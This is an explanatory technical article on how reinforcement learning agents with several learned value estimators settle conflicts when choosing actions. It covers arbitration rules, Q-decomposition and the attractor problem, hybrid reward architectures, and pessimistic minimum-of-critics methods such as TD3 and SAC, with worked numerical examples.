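# How agents with several learned value estimators settle conflicts when choosing an action

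## Several value estimators in one agent, and what counts as a conflict

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Developers use it to train game-playing programs and robot controllers, and to fine-tune language models. Most of these agents choose actions using a learned estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring, and many have several such estimates. A delivery robot might have one for punctuality and another for battery wear. A developer who distrusts any single learned grader of a chatbot's answers might train five. When different actions score highest on different estimates, the agent still has to take one, so its designers need a rule for choosing. The rules in use range from addition to voting, and two agents with identical estimates can behave quite differently under different rules.

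### States, actions and Q-values

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that observes a state, such as a vehicle's position or a patient's condition, takes an action and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the previous state and the action. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value.

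The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows some policy π afterwards:

Qπ(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from state s with action a

An action's Q-value depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. Driving close to a ditch, for example, has a higher Q-value for a steady driver than for one who swerves.

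An agent seldom knows its Q-values and has to learn them. The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, so most methods correct the current estimate using the agent's own estimate for the next state, instead of waiting for all the rewards to arrive. This is called bootstrapping. Suppose the agent values an action at 7, takes it, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state that it values at 8. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the training target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, and the agent moves its estimate part of the way from 7 towards 8.2. Bootstrapping is fast, but an error in a later estimate spreads to the earlier ones.

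The agent must also settle which later value goes into the target. Two classic algorithms differ exactly here:

- Sarsa uses the value of the next action that the agent actually takes: r + γQ(s′, a′).
- Q-learning uses the highest value available in the next state, whatever the agent then does: r + γ max Q(s′, ·).

Sarsa therefore learns the value of the policy that the agent follows, including its exploratory moves, while Q-learning learns the value of the best policy. In a standard textbook example, an agent walks along a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100, and one time in ten the agent moves at random to explore. Q-learning's values favour the short path along the edge, where a random move sometimes makes the agent fall. Sarsa's values take the random moves into account, so the agent learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward as long as the random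 moves continue.

### One quantity or several

Call any learned function that predicts future reward a value estimator. An agent can have several of them for two quite different reasons.

In the first case, all the estimators estimate the same quantity. They are usually critics, value estimators that learn alongside a policy, and they differ only in their random starting weights or the data they saw. The true Q-value is a single number, so if one critic values an action at 10 and another values it at 0, at least one is wrong. Designers use several critics because their errors partly cancel when averaged. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* (2020) illustrates the benefit with k models whose errors average zero and have the same variance σ². If the errors are also independent, averaging the models reduces the error variance to σ²/k, so three critics cut it to a third. The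 reduction is smaller when the errors tend to go in the same direction.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) ranks candidate treatments with an ensemble of three separately initialised networks. Each network has two outputs that estimate the values of the same 25 possible actions. The ensemble gives each candidate a cautious value estimate and a measure of how much the outputs differ.

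In the second case the estimators predict different things. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) splits an agent's reward into meaningful types and learns a Q-value for each. The total reward is the sum of the types, and the overall Q-value is the sum of the component Q-values, provided that they all describe the same policy. Here 10 and 0 can both be correct, because the action serves one purpose well and does nothing for the other. More data won't bring the two figures together, because the gap between them reflects a real trade-off.

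One agent may contain both kinds. *VaDar* (2026) trains an ensemble of critics, each of which outputs a value for every goal. It first averages the critics' values for each goal to deal with error. It then combines these averages using a set of weights to deal with the trade-off between goals.

It can be hard to tell from an agent's design whether its value estimators predict different quantities or the same one. The reward used to train each estimator is a better guide than the estimator's label. *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense* (d'Avila Garcez, Dutra and Alonso, 2018) studied an agent on a grid that had to collect some objects and avoid others. The agent learned a separate Q-function for each pairing of object types and added their values to choose a move. Every function was updated with the same reward, whichever object had produced it, so each was a partial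 view of one total. The paper warned that the functions may contradict one another, especially as objects multiply. Adding their values then doesn't guarantee the largest future reward, and taking the highest single value ignores lower ones that may still be relevant. The revised agent used each reward to update only the functions for the objects involved, and gave nearer objects more weight when choosing a move. Accuracy in the hardest test rose to nearly 100 per cent, from 70 per cent for an earlier system, but the learning and the choosing changed together, so the figure does not isolate the effect of either.

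### Conflicts and arbitration rules

Two estimators conflict in a state when they rank some pair of available actions in opposite orders. Suppose one estimator assigns two actions values of 10 and 8, and another assigns them 3 and 1. The estimates differ by seven points on each action, but the estimators don't conflict, because an agent following either one would choose the first action. If the first estimator instead assigned 5.1 and 5.0, and the second 5.0 and 5.1, they would conflict, though the choice would matter little by either estimate.

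Many systems measure disagreement without comparing how the estimators rank the actions. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025), for instance, uses the average absolute difference between all pairs of estimates for an action. On that measure, the harmless case above scores 7 for each action and the real conflict scores 0.1. The measure is a reasonable gauge of how uncertain a value is, but only a comparison of rankings shows whether that uncertainty affects the decision.

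An arbitration rule takes every estimator's value for every available action and returns the action to perform. *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory* (Chourasia and Singla, 2019) describes such rules as elections in which the estimators are the voters, the actions are the candidates and the Q-values are the ballots. Cardinal rules, such as taking the mean, use the size of the values. Ordinal rules use only the order in which each estimator ranks the actions. For example, a majority vote counts how many estimators rank each action first, and a rank vote adds up each action's positions in the rankings. The agent can also draw one estimator at random and follow it for a whole episode.

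The arbitration rule alone can greatly change an agent's score. Chourasia and Singla ran agents with ten estimators each on simulated puzzles, with the same formula for updating each estimator. In a puzzle where the agent had to find the key to a locked room, the average score over 48 runs was 0.10 with the mean, 0.09 with the rank vote, 0.53 with the majority vote and 0.90 with the randomly drawn estimator. These puzzles give no reward until the agent succeeds, which favours rules that make it try many different things. The result is therefore strong evidence that arbitration affects what an agent discovers while learning, but weak evidence about which rule picks the best action once learning is over.

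### Three estimators, three actions

The following case separates three common rules.

| Action | Estimator 1 | Estimator 2 | Estimator 3 | Mean | Minimum | Times ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4.67 | 3 | 2 |

Choosing the action with the highest mean value gives A, choosing the one with the highest minimum gives B, and a vote by top choices gives C. Estimators 1 and 2 conflict over every pair because they rank the actions in opposite orders. Estimators 2 and 3 both rank C first but conflict over A and B.

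The rules also respond to different changes in the estimates. Subtracting 5 from all of estimator 3's values changes no rankings, and the mean still picks A and the vote still picks C. But the minima become 0, −1 and 1, so the minimum rule switches from B to C. Raising estimator 1's value for A from 10 to 1,000 affects only the mean.

B is an odd winner because no weighted average of the three estimators selects it. B scores 4 whatever the weights. C scores less than 4 only if estimator 1 has more than half the weight, and then A scores more than 5.

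Suppose first that the three columns are noisy readings of one value. Then there is a right answer, and the task is to estimate it. If the errors are independent, average zero and are of similar size, the mean is the natural estimate, and A wins by a third of a point. But A's readings range from 0 to 10, and the standard error of its mean is about 2.9, almost nine times its lead.

Someone with prior expectations might well prefer C. Suppose the true values of such actions typically scatter around the overall average of 4.56 with a standard deviation of 1, and the spread of each action's readings shows how noisy they are. Combining that expectation with the readings lowers the estimate for A to 4.60 and for C only to 4.62, which puts C slightly ahead. With a standard deviation of 2, A leads again, by 4.70 to 4.65. B is behind in both cases. The argument for B depends instead on suspecting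 that the 10 is a fluke of the kind a maximising agent will seek out, or on thinking that a true value of 0 would be a disaster. Those are the usual reasons for pessimistic aggregation, which scores an action by its lowest estimate or subtracts a penalty for disagreement. If the agent can try A a few times to learn its true value, doing so is better than using any of the three rules.

Suppose instead that the columns are three goals of a delivery robot, namely speed, keeping clear of pedestrians, and saving its battery, and that every number is accurate. A is fast but scores zero for keeping clear of pedestrians. Using the mean is now a decision to trade the goals one for one, rather than a way to estimate a value. C overtakes A if the second goal counts for more than 1.2 times as much as each of the others, but further learning by the estimators cannot establish whether it should. The vote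 chooses C because C is best for two of the three goals, and does not account for the seven points of speed lost by choosing it.

The minimum makes more sense here than before, since a designer may want no goal to be served badly. But a robot that takes A one time in six and C otherwise averages 4.17, 4.17 and 5.83 on the three goals, which beats B on every one. Choosing B is defensible only if the designer cares about the worst-served goal on each individual occasion.

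So for noisy readings, the sensible action is A or C, depending on how noisy they are, and a statistician could help decide. For three goals, any of the three actions may be right, depending on what the designers want.

### Combining values in the choice or in the training target

In the example the estimates are finished and the rule merely reads them. A rule can also operate earlier, inside the training targets. Imagine a previous state from which one action leads, with a reward of 1 in each column, to the state in the table. With γ = 0.9, the targets for that earlier action depend on how the agent builds them:

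| How the agent builds the target | Estimator 1 | Estimator 2 | Estimator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From each estimator's own highest value | 10 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| From each estimator's value for A, the mean's choice | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| From the best minimum, shared by all | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The last row shows how combining estimates during training affects the later choice. All three estimators move towards 4.6, so their disagreement about the earlier action fades even though the agent has learned nothing new about the world. Any rule the agent then uses to choose that action has less conflict to resolve, and a rule that treats disagreement as a warning gets a weaker signal.

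The practice is common. *GEM* (2026) uses the minimum over its critics when computing values during training, and *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* learns how strongly disagreement should alter the target. But a penalty for disagreement can sometimes raise values when it is applied during training. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, studied this in offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed record of past behaviour. They compared critics that each learn from their own targets with critics that share a pessimistic target, the mean minus the standard deviation. With separate targets, each critic carries its own errors through all the later steps, and the agent subtracts the resulting spread at the end. A spread cannot be negative, so this penalty always lowers the value. With a shared target, the agent subtracts a penalty at every step, and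 the network generalises from those penalties to other states and actions, sometimes with the opposite sign, so the total can become a bonus. In a batch of 1,000 small simulations, after those liable to diverge were removed, 221 contained values that the penalties had raised.

The two versions differed by two lines of code. On tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze, critics with shared targets failed completely, while critics with separate targets beat the best earlier results. On easier walking tasks with four critics, sharing the minimum did no harm. With 64 critics, it markedly lowered performance in 7 of 12 settings.

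Pessimism in the critics' training targets also reduces how much pessimism the agent needs when choosing actions. The algorithm in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) subtracts a tuned penalty when training the critics and uses the minimum of their estimates when training the policy. Because those estimates are already pessimistic, replacing the minimum with the mean still gave reasonable results, although the minimum did best.

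Designers can avoid the interaction by combining only critics that have finished training. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (Zhao and Chen, 2026) combines four such critics, whose training encouraged different degrees of optimism about later actions, and uses the combined value only to derive a policy. Since no critic learns from the combined value, it need not satisfy the equation that links each value to the next. On six maze tasks, weights that varied with the state gave a total score of 404, compared with 369 for equal weights and 399 for the best single critic picked with hindsight. Shuffling the scores used to set the weights reduced the total to 168. The critics were the same each time, so the differences come from how they were combined. Such a rule doesn't affect learning only because the data are fixed. In an agent that gathers its own experience,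 the rule determines which actions the agent tries, and therefore what every estimator learns from.

For separate goals, a shared target is a different kind of mistake. An estimator that learns the 4.6 in the last row no longer measures its own goal, whether that is the robot's speed, its distance from pedestrians or its battery use. Each goal needs its own target, so only the first two rows remain as options. Those rows differ most for estimator 2. Its target of 5.5 is correct if the agent goes on to take C, but an agent that follows the mean takes A, which makes the correct target 1. With the target of 5.5, the estimator values an action as if it would itself choose every later one, an error that Russell and Zimdars (2003) named the illusion of control in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

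## Adding up values that each estimator computed as if it were in charge

Russell and Zimdars proposed Q-decomposition, a design that builds one agent from several subagents. Each subagent has its own reward function and learns its own Q-values. In every state, the subagents send these values to a central arbitrator, which adds them up for each action and takes the action with the largest sum. If they sent only their recommended actions, the arbitrator could miss that action. For example, if one subagent values three actions at 10, 9 and 0 and another values them at 0, 9 and 10, neither would recommend the middle action, even though its sum is 18 and the other two sums are 10.

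Whether the sum is a sound guide depends on how the subagents learn. Russell and Zimdars showed that the agent as a whole learns the best policy for the total reward if each subagent uses Sarsa, but generally not if each uses Q-learning, even when the rewards are the same and the arbitrator adds the values in the same way. In the same year, Sprague and Ballard (2003) proposed an equivalent method, GM-Sarsa(0), in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)*. They objected that earlier methods found the best policy for each goal separately and then merged the results, which may not work well together.

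### Why the values of a shared policy add up

The Q-values for the parts of a reward add up to the overall Q-value if they all describe one policy π and use the same discount factor:

Qπ(s, a) = Qπ₁(s, a) + Qπ₂(s, a) + …

Both sides are expectations over the same future states and actions, and the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations. *VaDar* gives the short proof, which also covers rewards with fixed weights. The equality holds even if the goals conflict. If π does poorly on the second goal, Qπ₂ is low, which lowers the sum by the correct amount.

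Sarsa satisfies the condition of a single policy, because the arbitrator chose the next action in every subagent's target. If the subagents also share a step size α, adding up their updates gives

Q ← Q + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q]

where Q and r are now the totals. This is the ordinary Sarsa update for a single learner that receives the whole reward. The decomposed agent therefore learns what that learner would have learned. It also inherits the usual guarantee of reaching the best policy, provided that it keeps trying every action and its random exploration gradually dies away.

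### A sum of maxima in place of the maximum of a sum

With Q-learning, the subagents' targets add up to

r + γ[max Q₁(s′, ·) + max Q₂(s′, ·) + …]

whereas a single Q-learner with the whole reward would use

r + γ max[Q₁(s′, ·) + Q₂(s′, ·) + …]

Each maximum in the upper expression can come from a different action, whereas every term in the lower one must use the same action. The upper expression is therefore never smaller, and the two are equal only when the same action is best for every subagent.

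For the delivery robot with three goals, the estimators' highest values were 10, 5 and 6, which add up to 21. To collect all three, the robot would have to take actions A and C at the same time. Its best single action is A, which totals 15. After discounting, the three training targets for the earlier action add up to 21.9 instead of 16.5.

More data will not remove this surplus, because it makes each estimator more accurate about the policy that would be best for its own goal, and the agent will not follow that policy. Bootstrapping also carries the surplus back to earlier states, where it adds to any surplus that arises there.

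Overvaluation is largest for actions that leave a conflict open, because each estimator's value is still computed as if the agent will go on to pursue that estimator's goal. Once the agent commits to one goal and gives up the other, the overvaluation disappears. The summed values are therefore biased towards putting off the decision, whereas overvaluing all actions equally would do no harm.

### Attractors

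*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) showed that this bias can stop an agent completely. In the paper's simplest example, the agent can wait, go to goal 1 or go to goal 2, and reaching either goal ends the episode. Suppose each goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Action | Estimator 1 | Estimator 2 | Sum | True value if the agent then acts well |
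|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Go to goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither estimator ranks waiting first. Estimator 1 values it at 0.9 because the agent could go to goal 1 on the next step, and estimator 2 values it at 0.9 because the agent could go to goal 2. Only one of these can happen. The agent still waits, and because its state and the values stay the same, it keeps waiting and never collects anything.

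The agent would stop waiting if each estimator computed its values for the policy the agent actually follows. If that policy is to always wait, both estimators assign waiting a value of 0, so going to either goal wins with a sum of 1. Once the policy is to go to goal 1, estimator 1 assigns waiting a value of 0.9 and estimator 2 assigns it 0. The sum for waiting is then 0.9, which is still less than 1, so the agent keeps going to the goal.

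Laroche and colleagues compare the halted agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it cannot choose between food and water. They note that a coin toss would save the donkey, because its options are equally good, whereas the agent rates waiting above either goal. If goal 2 were worth only 0.8, waiting would still score 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, against 1 for the better goal. In general, the agent waits when γ is greater than the better goal's share of the total reward. At γ = 0.9, it would move only if one goal were worth at least nine times as much as the other.

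Goals need not exclude each other for this to happen. In another of the paper's examples an agent on a grid has a wall to the south and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Moving towards one fruit takes it further from the other two. Each estimator credits the agent with walking straight to its own fruit, so the sums are:

- walking into the wall and so staying put: 3γ²
- moving towards any fruit: γ + 2γ³

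Staying put scores higher than moving when 2γ² − 3γ + 1 is negative, which is true for every γ between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 0.9, staying put scores 2.43 and moving scores 2.36, and this three per cent margin keeps the agent against the wall indefinitely. If no other walls are in the way, the best route collects the fruits on the second, sixth and tenth moves and has a value of 1.88. Wasting one move first reduces that to 1.69.

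Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. A state is an attractor if γ times the sum of the estimators' highest values is larger than the highest summed value of any action other than staying. In an attractor, the agent will stay if it can. If it has no way to stay, it may instead wander among several attractors without ever reaching a goal.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues saw a trained agent get stuck this way. Their grid world contained gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster, each with its own estimator, and taking a treasure ended the episode. In the cell just below a treasure, the agent walked into the wall until time ran out. The separate values showed why. The gold estimator predicted gold for every move except taking the treasure, because after any other move the agent could still fetch the gold,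 though it never did. Agents whose estimators all learned the value of the joint choice found the best route.

In the same paper's moon-landing game, an agent with separately maximised values never learned to land. Instead, it chose to crash with its engines off, which avoided the penalties for fuel, speed and tilting. The illusion of control may not be the only cause, because the optimisation method also gave some of the penalty estimators large positive values, even though penalties can only be negative.

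### What rules attractors out

One of the two conditions that Laroche and colleagues prove sufficient is that no action is ever worse for any estimator than losing a turn. This can hold in scheduling, where working on one job only delays the others. It fails when reaching one goal ends the episode, and in most navigation, where moving towards one place means moving away from another.

The other condition applies to deterministic tasks in which the agent can undo every move and no reward is negative. In these tasks, no state is an attractor if γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four directions of movement, the limit is 1/3. In practice, a limit of 1/(n − 2) is enough, because an attractor only traps an agent that has some way of staying in it. With four directions, this limit is 0.5, as in the three-fruit example.

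At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.1% of its value, so the agent escapes attractors by ignoring nearly everything that isn't close by. The absence of attractors also doesn't make the agent's policy optimal, only ensures that the agent keeps making progress towards some goal while it can.

### Three assumptions about later actions

The alternative is to change what each estimator assumes about the agent's later actions. Laroche and colleagues distinguish three such assumptions, which they name after ways of giving advice.

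| Planning | Next action in each estimator's target | What the summed values describe |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | The best one for that estimator | No policy the agent could follow, if the estimators conflict |
| Agnostic | A random one | An agent that moves at random |
| Empathic | The one with the largest sum | The best policy for the total reward |

Egocentric planning is the Q-learning version described above. In agnostic planning, all the estimators evaluate the same random policy, so their values add up correctly and there are no attractors. In the two-goal example, each estimator assigns waiting a value of 0.43, and the sum, 0.86, is less than the value of 1 for reaching a goal. But these values are correct for an agent that moves at random, so an agent that relies on them to choose actions will be too cautious. Suppose half of the possible moves on a bridge lead over the edge,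 and the penalty for falling is ten times the reward for reaching the far side. A random walker should stay off the bridge, but a careful agent could cross it safely. Choosing the action with the largest agnostic sum is guaranteed only to do better than moving at random.

Empathic planning first finds the action with the largest summed value in the next state, and every estimator then uses its own value for that action. The maximum is again taken over the sum, so the totals satisfy the same equation as the values of a single optimal learner. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the same update. They prefer it to Sarsa because, if exploration continues at a constant rate during training, Sarsa's values allow for random moves that the deployed agent usually no longer makes, while values based on the joint best action describe the deployed agent. The usual proof for Q-learning shows that the total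 converges. Convergence of the separate values is harder to prove because their targets shift whenever the joint choice changes, but Juozapaitis and colleagues proved it for values stored in a table. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved that the expected total also converges to the optimum when the agent learns the joint distribution of all the rewards instead of their averages.

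These guarantees require every estimator to receive the whole state. Designers often split a reward precisely so that each estimator needs only a small part of the state. But an estimator whose input covers only one fruit can't predict the whole agent's next action, which also depends on the other fruits, so the proof for empathic planning no longer applies. Egocentric planning needs only the estimator's own best action, and agnostic planning only a random one, so both still converge reliably, provided that each estimator's input is enough to predict its next input. However, neither converges to the right total, because the egocentric total is too high and the agnostic total is the one for a random walker.

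### Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues measured how much this matters in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man game played in a maze with 76 positions. At the start of each game, every position except the player's has a 50% chance of holding a fruit, so there are 37.5 fruits on average. The player gains 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 points for touching either of two randomly moving ghosts. A game lasts at most 300 moves. The full game has about 10²⁸ states, but with one estimator for each possible fruit and one for each ghost, each fruit estimator handles only 76 states and each ghost estimator 5,776.

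The egocentric agent with γ = 0.9 went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there, moving only when a ghost came close. It scored barely better than a simple linear learner without separate estimators. With γ = 0.4, below the practical limit of 0.5, the same design played almost perfectly. The agnostic agent did fairly well but rarely ate all the fruit, because the negative value it assigned to the ghosts outweighed the value of the last few pieces even when the ghosts were far away. The empathic agent with γ = 0.9 was nearly optimal after 10 of the 50 rounds of training, although its estimators received only part of the state. They had no guarantee of converging, but Laroche and colleagues never saw them fail to do so.

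The short-sighted egocentric agent learned slightly faster than the empathic one and finished games about 20 moves sooner, but Pac-Boy suits it because heading for the nearest fruit is close to the best strategy there. It coped poorly when the researchers added noise to every reward. At γ = 0.4, a fruit six moves away is worth about 0.01, the same as the standard deviation of the weaker noise they used. At γ = 0.9, it is worth 0.59. The empathic agent outperformed the egocentric one even when the noise in its rewards had 100 times the variance.

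Egocentric values do have the advantage of being easy to learn. On a small grid with five fruits, Laroche and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples of correct values. The optimal values depend on the best order for collecting the fruits, while the egocentric ones depend only on the distance to each fruit. In theory the optimal values lead to much better play, but the networks learned them so poorly that those trained on egocentric values played better, especially with a separate output for each fruit. This advantage shrank sharply as γ approached 1 and attractors appeared. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly defends adding separately optimised values as a simple way to reach an approximate solution that has worked well in practice.

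### The hybrid reward architecture

The best-known success of adding values came from the same research group. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) trained a network with a separate value head for each part of the reward and chose the action with the largest summed value. In the basic version, each head maximised its own reward. They acknowledge that adding these values generally doesn't lead to optimal play, and propose using the values of a random policy instead. In a test with five fruits on a grid, the random-policy version did better.

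The group also used random-policy values for Ms. Pac-Man, then one of the harder Atari games. The agent learned nearly 1,800 value functions, each for reaching one location on one of the maps. For each pellet, fruit and ghost, it took the values from the function for the object's current location and multiplied them by a weight for that kind of object. The agent scored 25,304 points from the standard start and 23,770 from random starts. The human scores used for comparison were 15,693 and 15,375, and the best earlier programs had reached 6,673 and 2,251. Another version, which also memorised sequences of moves that had completed a level, reached 999,990 points, the most that the game can display.

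These scores are poor evidence about addition itself, because the agent had a lot of built-in knowledge about the game. It received the positions of the objects instead of raw pixels. That doesn't explain much, since a standard learner scored only 2,423 with the same positions, compared with 2,168 from pixels. But the researchers also specified how the reward divides among the objects and what each object is worth.

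Simple addition also failed at one point. The agent's score rose to about 10,000 and then fell, because as the agent learned to avoid ghosts, the last few pellets were no longer enough to draw it out. The researchers had to rescale the values for scoring points before adding the values for ghosts. Because all the agent's heads evaluated the same random policy, it had the excessive caution of agnostic planning rather than the illusion of control. Putting different rewards on one scale was a separate problem.

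### Value heads in 2025 and 2026

More recent systems that divide a reward among value heads usually also have a separate policy network that chooses the actions. This makes the illusion of control easy to avoid, because the obvious choice is for every head to evaluate that policy. In *VaDar*, which trains robots on long tasks with many subgoals, the target for every subgoal uses the shared policy's next action rather than one chosen by that subgoal's head.

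*Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) makes this distinction by giving its critic two goals as input: the final goal that the policy is pursuing, and an intermediate goal whose reward the critic predicts. The critic can therefore estimate how likely an agent heading for the exit is to pass through the kitchen, and how soon, rather than estimating this for an agent heading for the kitchen. During training, a planner lists the intermediate goals on the way to the final one, and the policy learns to maximise the sum of the critic's values for them. Because all these values describe the same policy, the sum is exact if the critic is accurate. The method had the best average result over five simulated tasks when compared with methods that used the same planner and basic learning algorithm.

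Heads that serve different purposes can also share a policy. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) fine-tunes an image generator on three rewards using PPO, an algorithm whose critic evaluates the current policy. Separate heads gave better results on all three rewards than one head trained to predict them all. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) also trains one head for each part of a robot's reward, but deals with conflict when it updates the policy. If two parts of the reward push the policy's parameters in opposing directions, the method removes the opposing component from the lower-priority part's update.

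With perfect estimates, the sum equals the value that a single critic would learn from the total reward, but the *VaDar* experiments suggest that separate critics can be easier for a network to learn. A version that added up the subgoal rewards first and trained one critic on the total failed to learn the harder kitchen tasks. In another test, a robot had to push a block into place without touching an obstacle, and the researchers varied the weight on safety from 0.1 to 10. With a single critic, success fell almost to zero at weights of 5 and above. With separate critics, it fell only moderately at 5, and the robot still made some progress at 10. The researchers attribute the difference to the critics' training targets. Each separate critic has the same target whatever the weight, while a large safety penalty dominates the single critic's target.

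The exact equality also requires fixed weights, but *VaDar* changes the weights during tasks with subgoals as the robot completes each subgoal. All the heads still evaluate the same policy, so no head's estimate assumes that the head will control the robot later. But the sum applies the current weights to all future rewards, even though different weights will shape what the policy learns to do in later states.

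## Taking the pessimistic view among critics of the same value

When several critics estimate the same value, many popular algorithms use the lowest estimate. Averaging would partly cancel the critics' errors, but designers choose the lowest because the agent looks for the action with the highest estimated value, and that search favours actions whose values are too high.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

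Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and an agent estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate overestimates its value by 1.54 on average. The overestimate grows with the number of actions and averages about 3.2 with 1,024 of them. *GEM* by default samples 1,024 candidate actions and takes the one with the best score, so it subtracts a penalty for disagreement among its critics before comparing the actions.

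In general, if the errors ε average zero, then

E[max(Q(s, ·) + ε)] ≥ max Q(s, ·)

In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) trace this result to Thrun and Schwartz (1993).

More data may not help if it is unevenly spread. Chen and colleagues give an example with two options, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Each reading has a standard deviation of 1, and the dataset contains many readings of the first option but only one of the second. However large the dataset grows, that single reading beats the well-measured average about 16 per cent of the time, and an agent that trusts the averages then picks the worthless option. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that depends on the number of readings n:

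score = average reading − √(2 log(4A/δ) / n)

Here A is the number of options and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With δ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.09 for an option with 1,000 readings and 2.96 for an option with one reading. The rule now picks the worthless option in fewer than one in 10,000 datasets. The rule works well whenever the data include the best option often enough, even if they hardly cover the others.

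### How bootstrapping compounds the error

Q-learning puts the highest estimate into its training targets, so an error in one state becomes part of the value of the states before it. Suppose every target is too high by 0.1, on top of any error it inherits from later states. The value of the first action is then too high by

0.1 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − γ)

which is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99.

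Chen and colleagues calculate how much extra data this requires. To reach a given accuracy, Q-learning needs a number of samples that grows in the worst case as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, while the best methods need only 1/(1 − γ)³. At γ = 0.99, Q-learning therefore needs about 100 times as many samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. The gap disappears when each state has only one action, so that there is nothing to maximise over, which fits the usual explanation that overestimation causes it.

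An actor-critic agent chooses actions with a policy network rather than by calculating a maximum, but training still pushes the policy towards actions that the critic values highly. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that under mild conditions this also leads to overestimation. They then tested two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, and in both the critic's average value over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the reward that the policy went on to collect. The errors can also compound. If the critic overrates a poor action, the policy shifts towards it, and later targets then include the inflated value.

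An agent that still gathers experience can correct some of these errors, because it tries the overrated action and gets less reward than predicted. An offline agent has only a fixed dataset and cannot test its estimates this way, which is why the most pessimistic rules come from offline learning.

### The lower of two estimates

An older remedy, double Q-learning, uses two estimators. As *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes it, one estimator selects the next action and the other supplies its value for the training target. If their errors are independent, the second estimator is no more likely to overestimate the action the first one picked than any other action.

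Fujimoto and colleagues found that this wasn't enough for actor-critic agents. A common shortcut uses a delayed copy of the critic as the second estimator, but the copy was too similar to the original to help much. Two separately trained critics did better, but they still learned from the same stored experience and from each other's values, so their errors were not independent. The researchers' algorithm, TD3, therefore used the lower of the two values in the target for both critics:

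y = r + γ min[Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)]

They knew that taking the minimum might make the values too low, but preferred this to making them too high. A policy learns to choose overrated actions, which spreads their inflated values to earlier states, but it learns to avoid underrated ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same argument to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that also takes the minimum. It adds that underestimation may slow the policy's improvement, whereas overestimation can drive the policy towards actions that only look good. A weakness of this argument is that an agent that avoids an underrated action also fails to collect the experience that would correct its value.

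### From two critics to hundreds

Later algorithms varied the number of critics and the way of combining them:

| Rule | Value of the next action in the training target |
|---|---|
| TD3 and SAC | the lower of two critics |
| REDQ | the lower of two critics drawn at random from a larger pool |
| SAC-N | the lowest of N critics |
| EDAC | the lowest of N critics, with a training penalty for critics that are too alike |
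| Lower bound | mean − κ × standard deviation |
| Quantile | the k-th lowest of N critics |

A simple model shows how pessimistic the minimum is. If N critics give independent, normally distributed estimates with mean μ and standard deviation σ, their minimum averages

μ − c(N)σ

where c(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. It is 0.56 for two critics, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 2.25 for 50 and 3.04 for 500. It has no upper limit, but grows ever more slowly.

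Suppose the critics' estimates for action A have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and those for action B have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Critics | Expected minimum for A | Expected minimum for B | How often the minimum picks A | How often the mean picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.74 | 7.44 | 54% | 75% |
| 4 | 5.88 | 6.97 | 36% | 83% |
| 10 | 3.85 | 6.46 | 13% | 94% |

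A has the higher expected minimum with two critics, but B has the higher one with three or four, although nothing about either action has changed. B overtakes A once c(N) exceeds 2/3, the difference between the means divided by the difference between the spreads.

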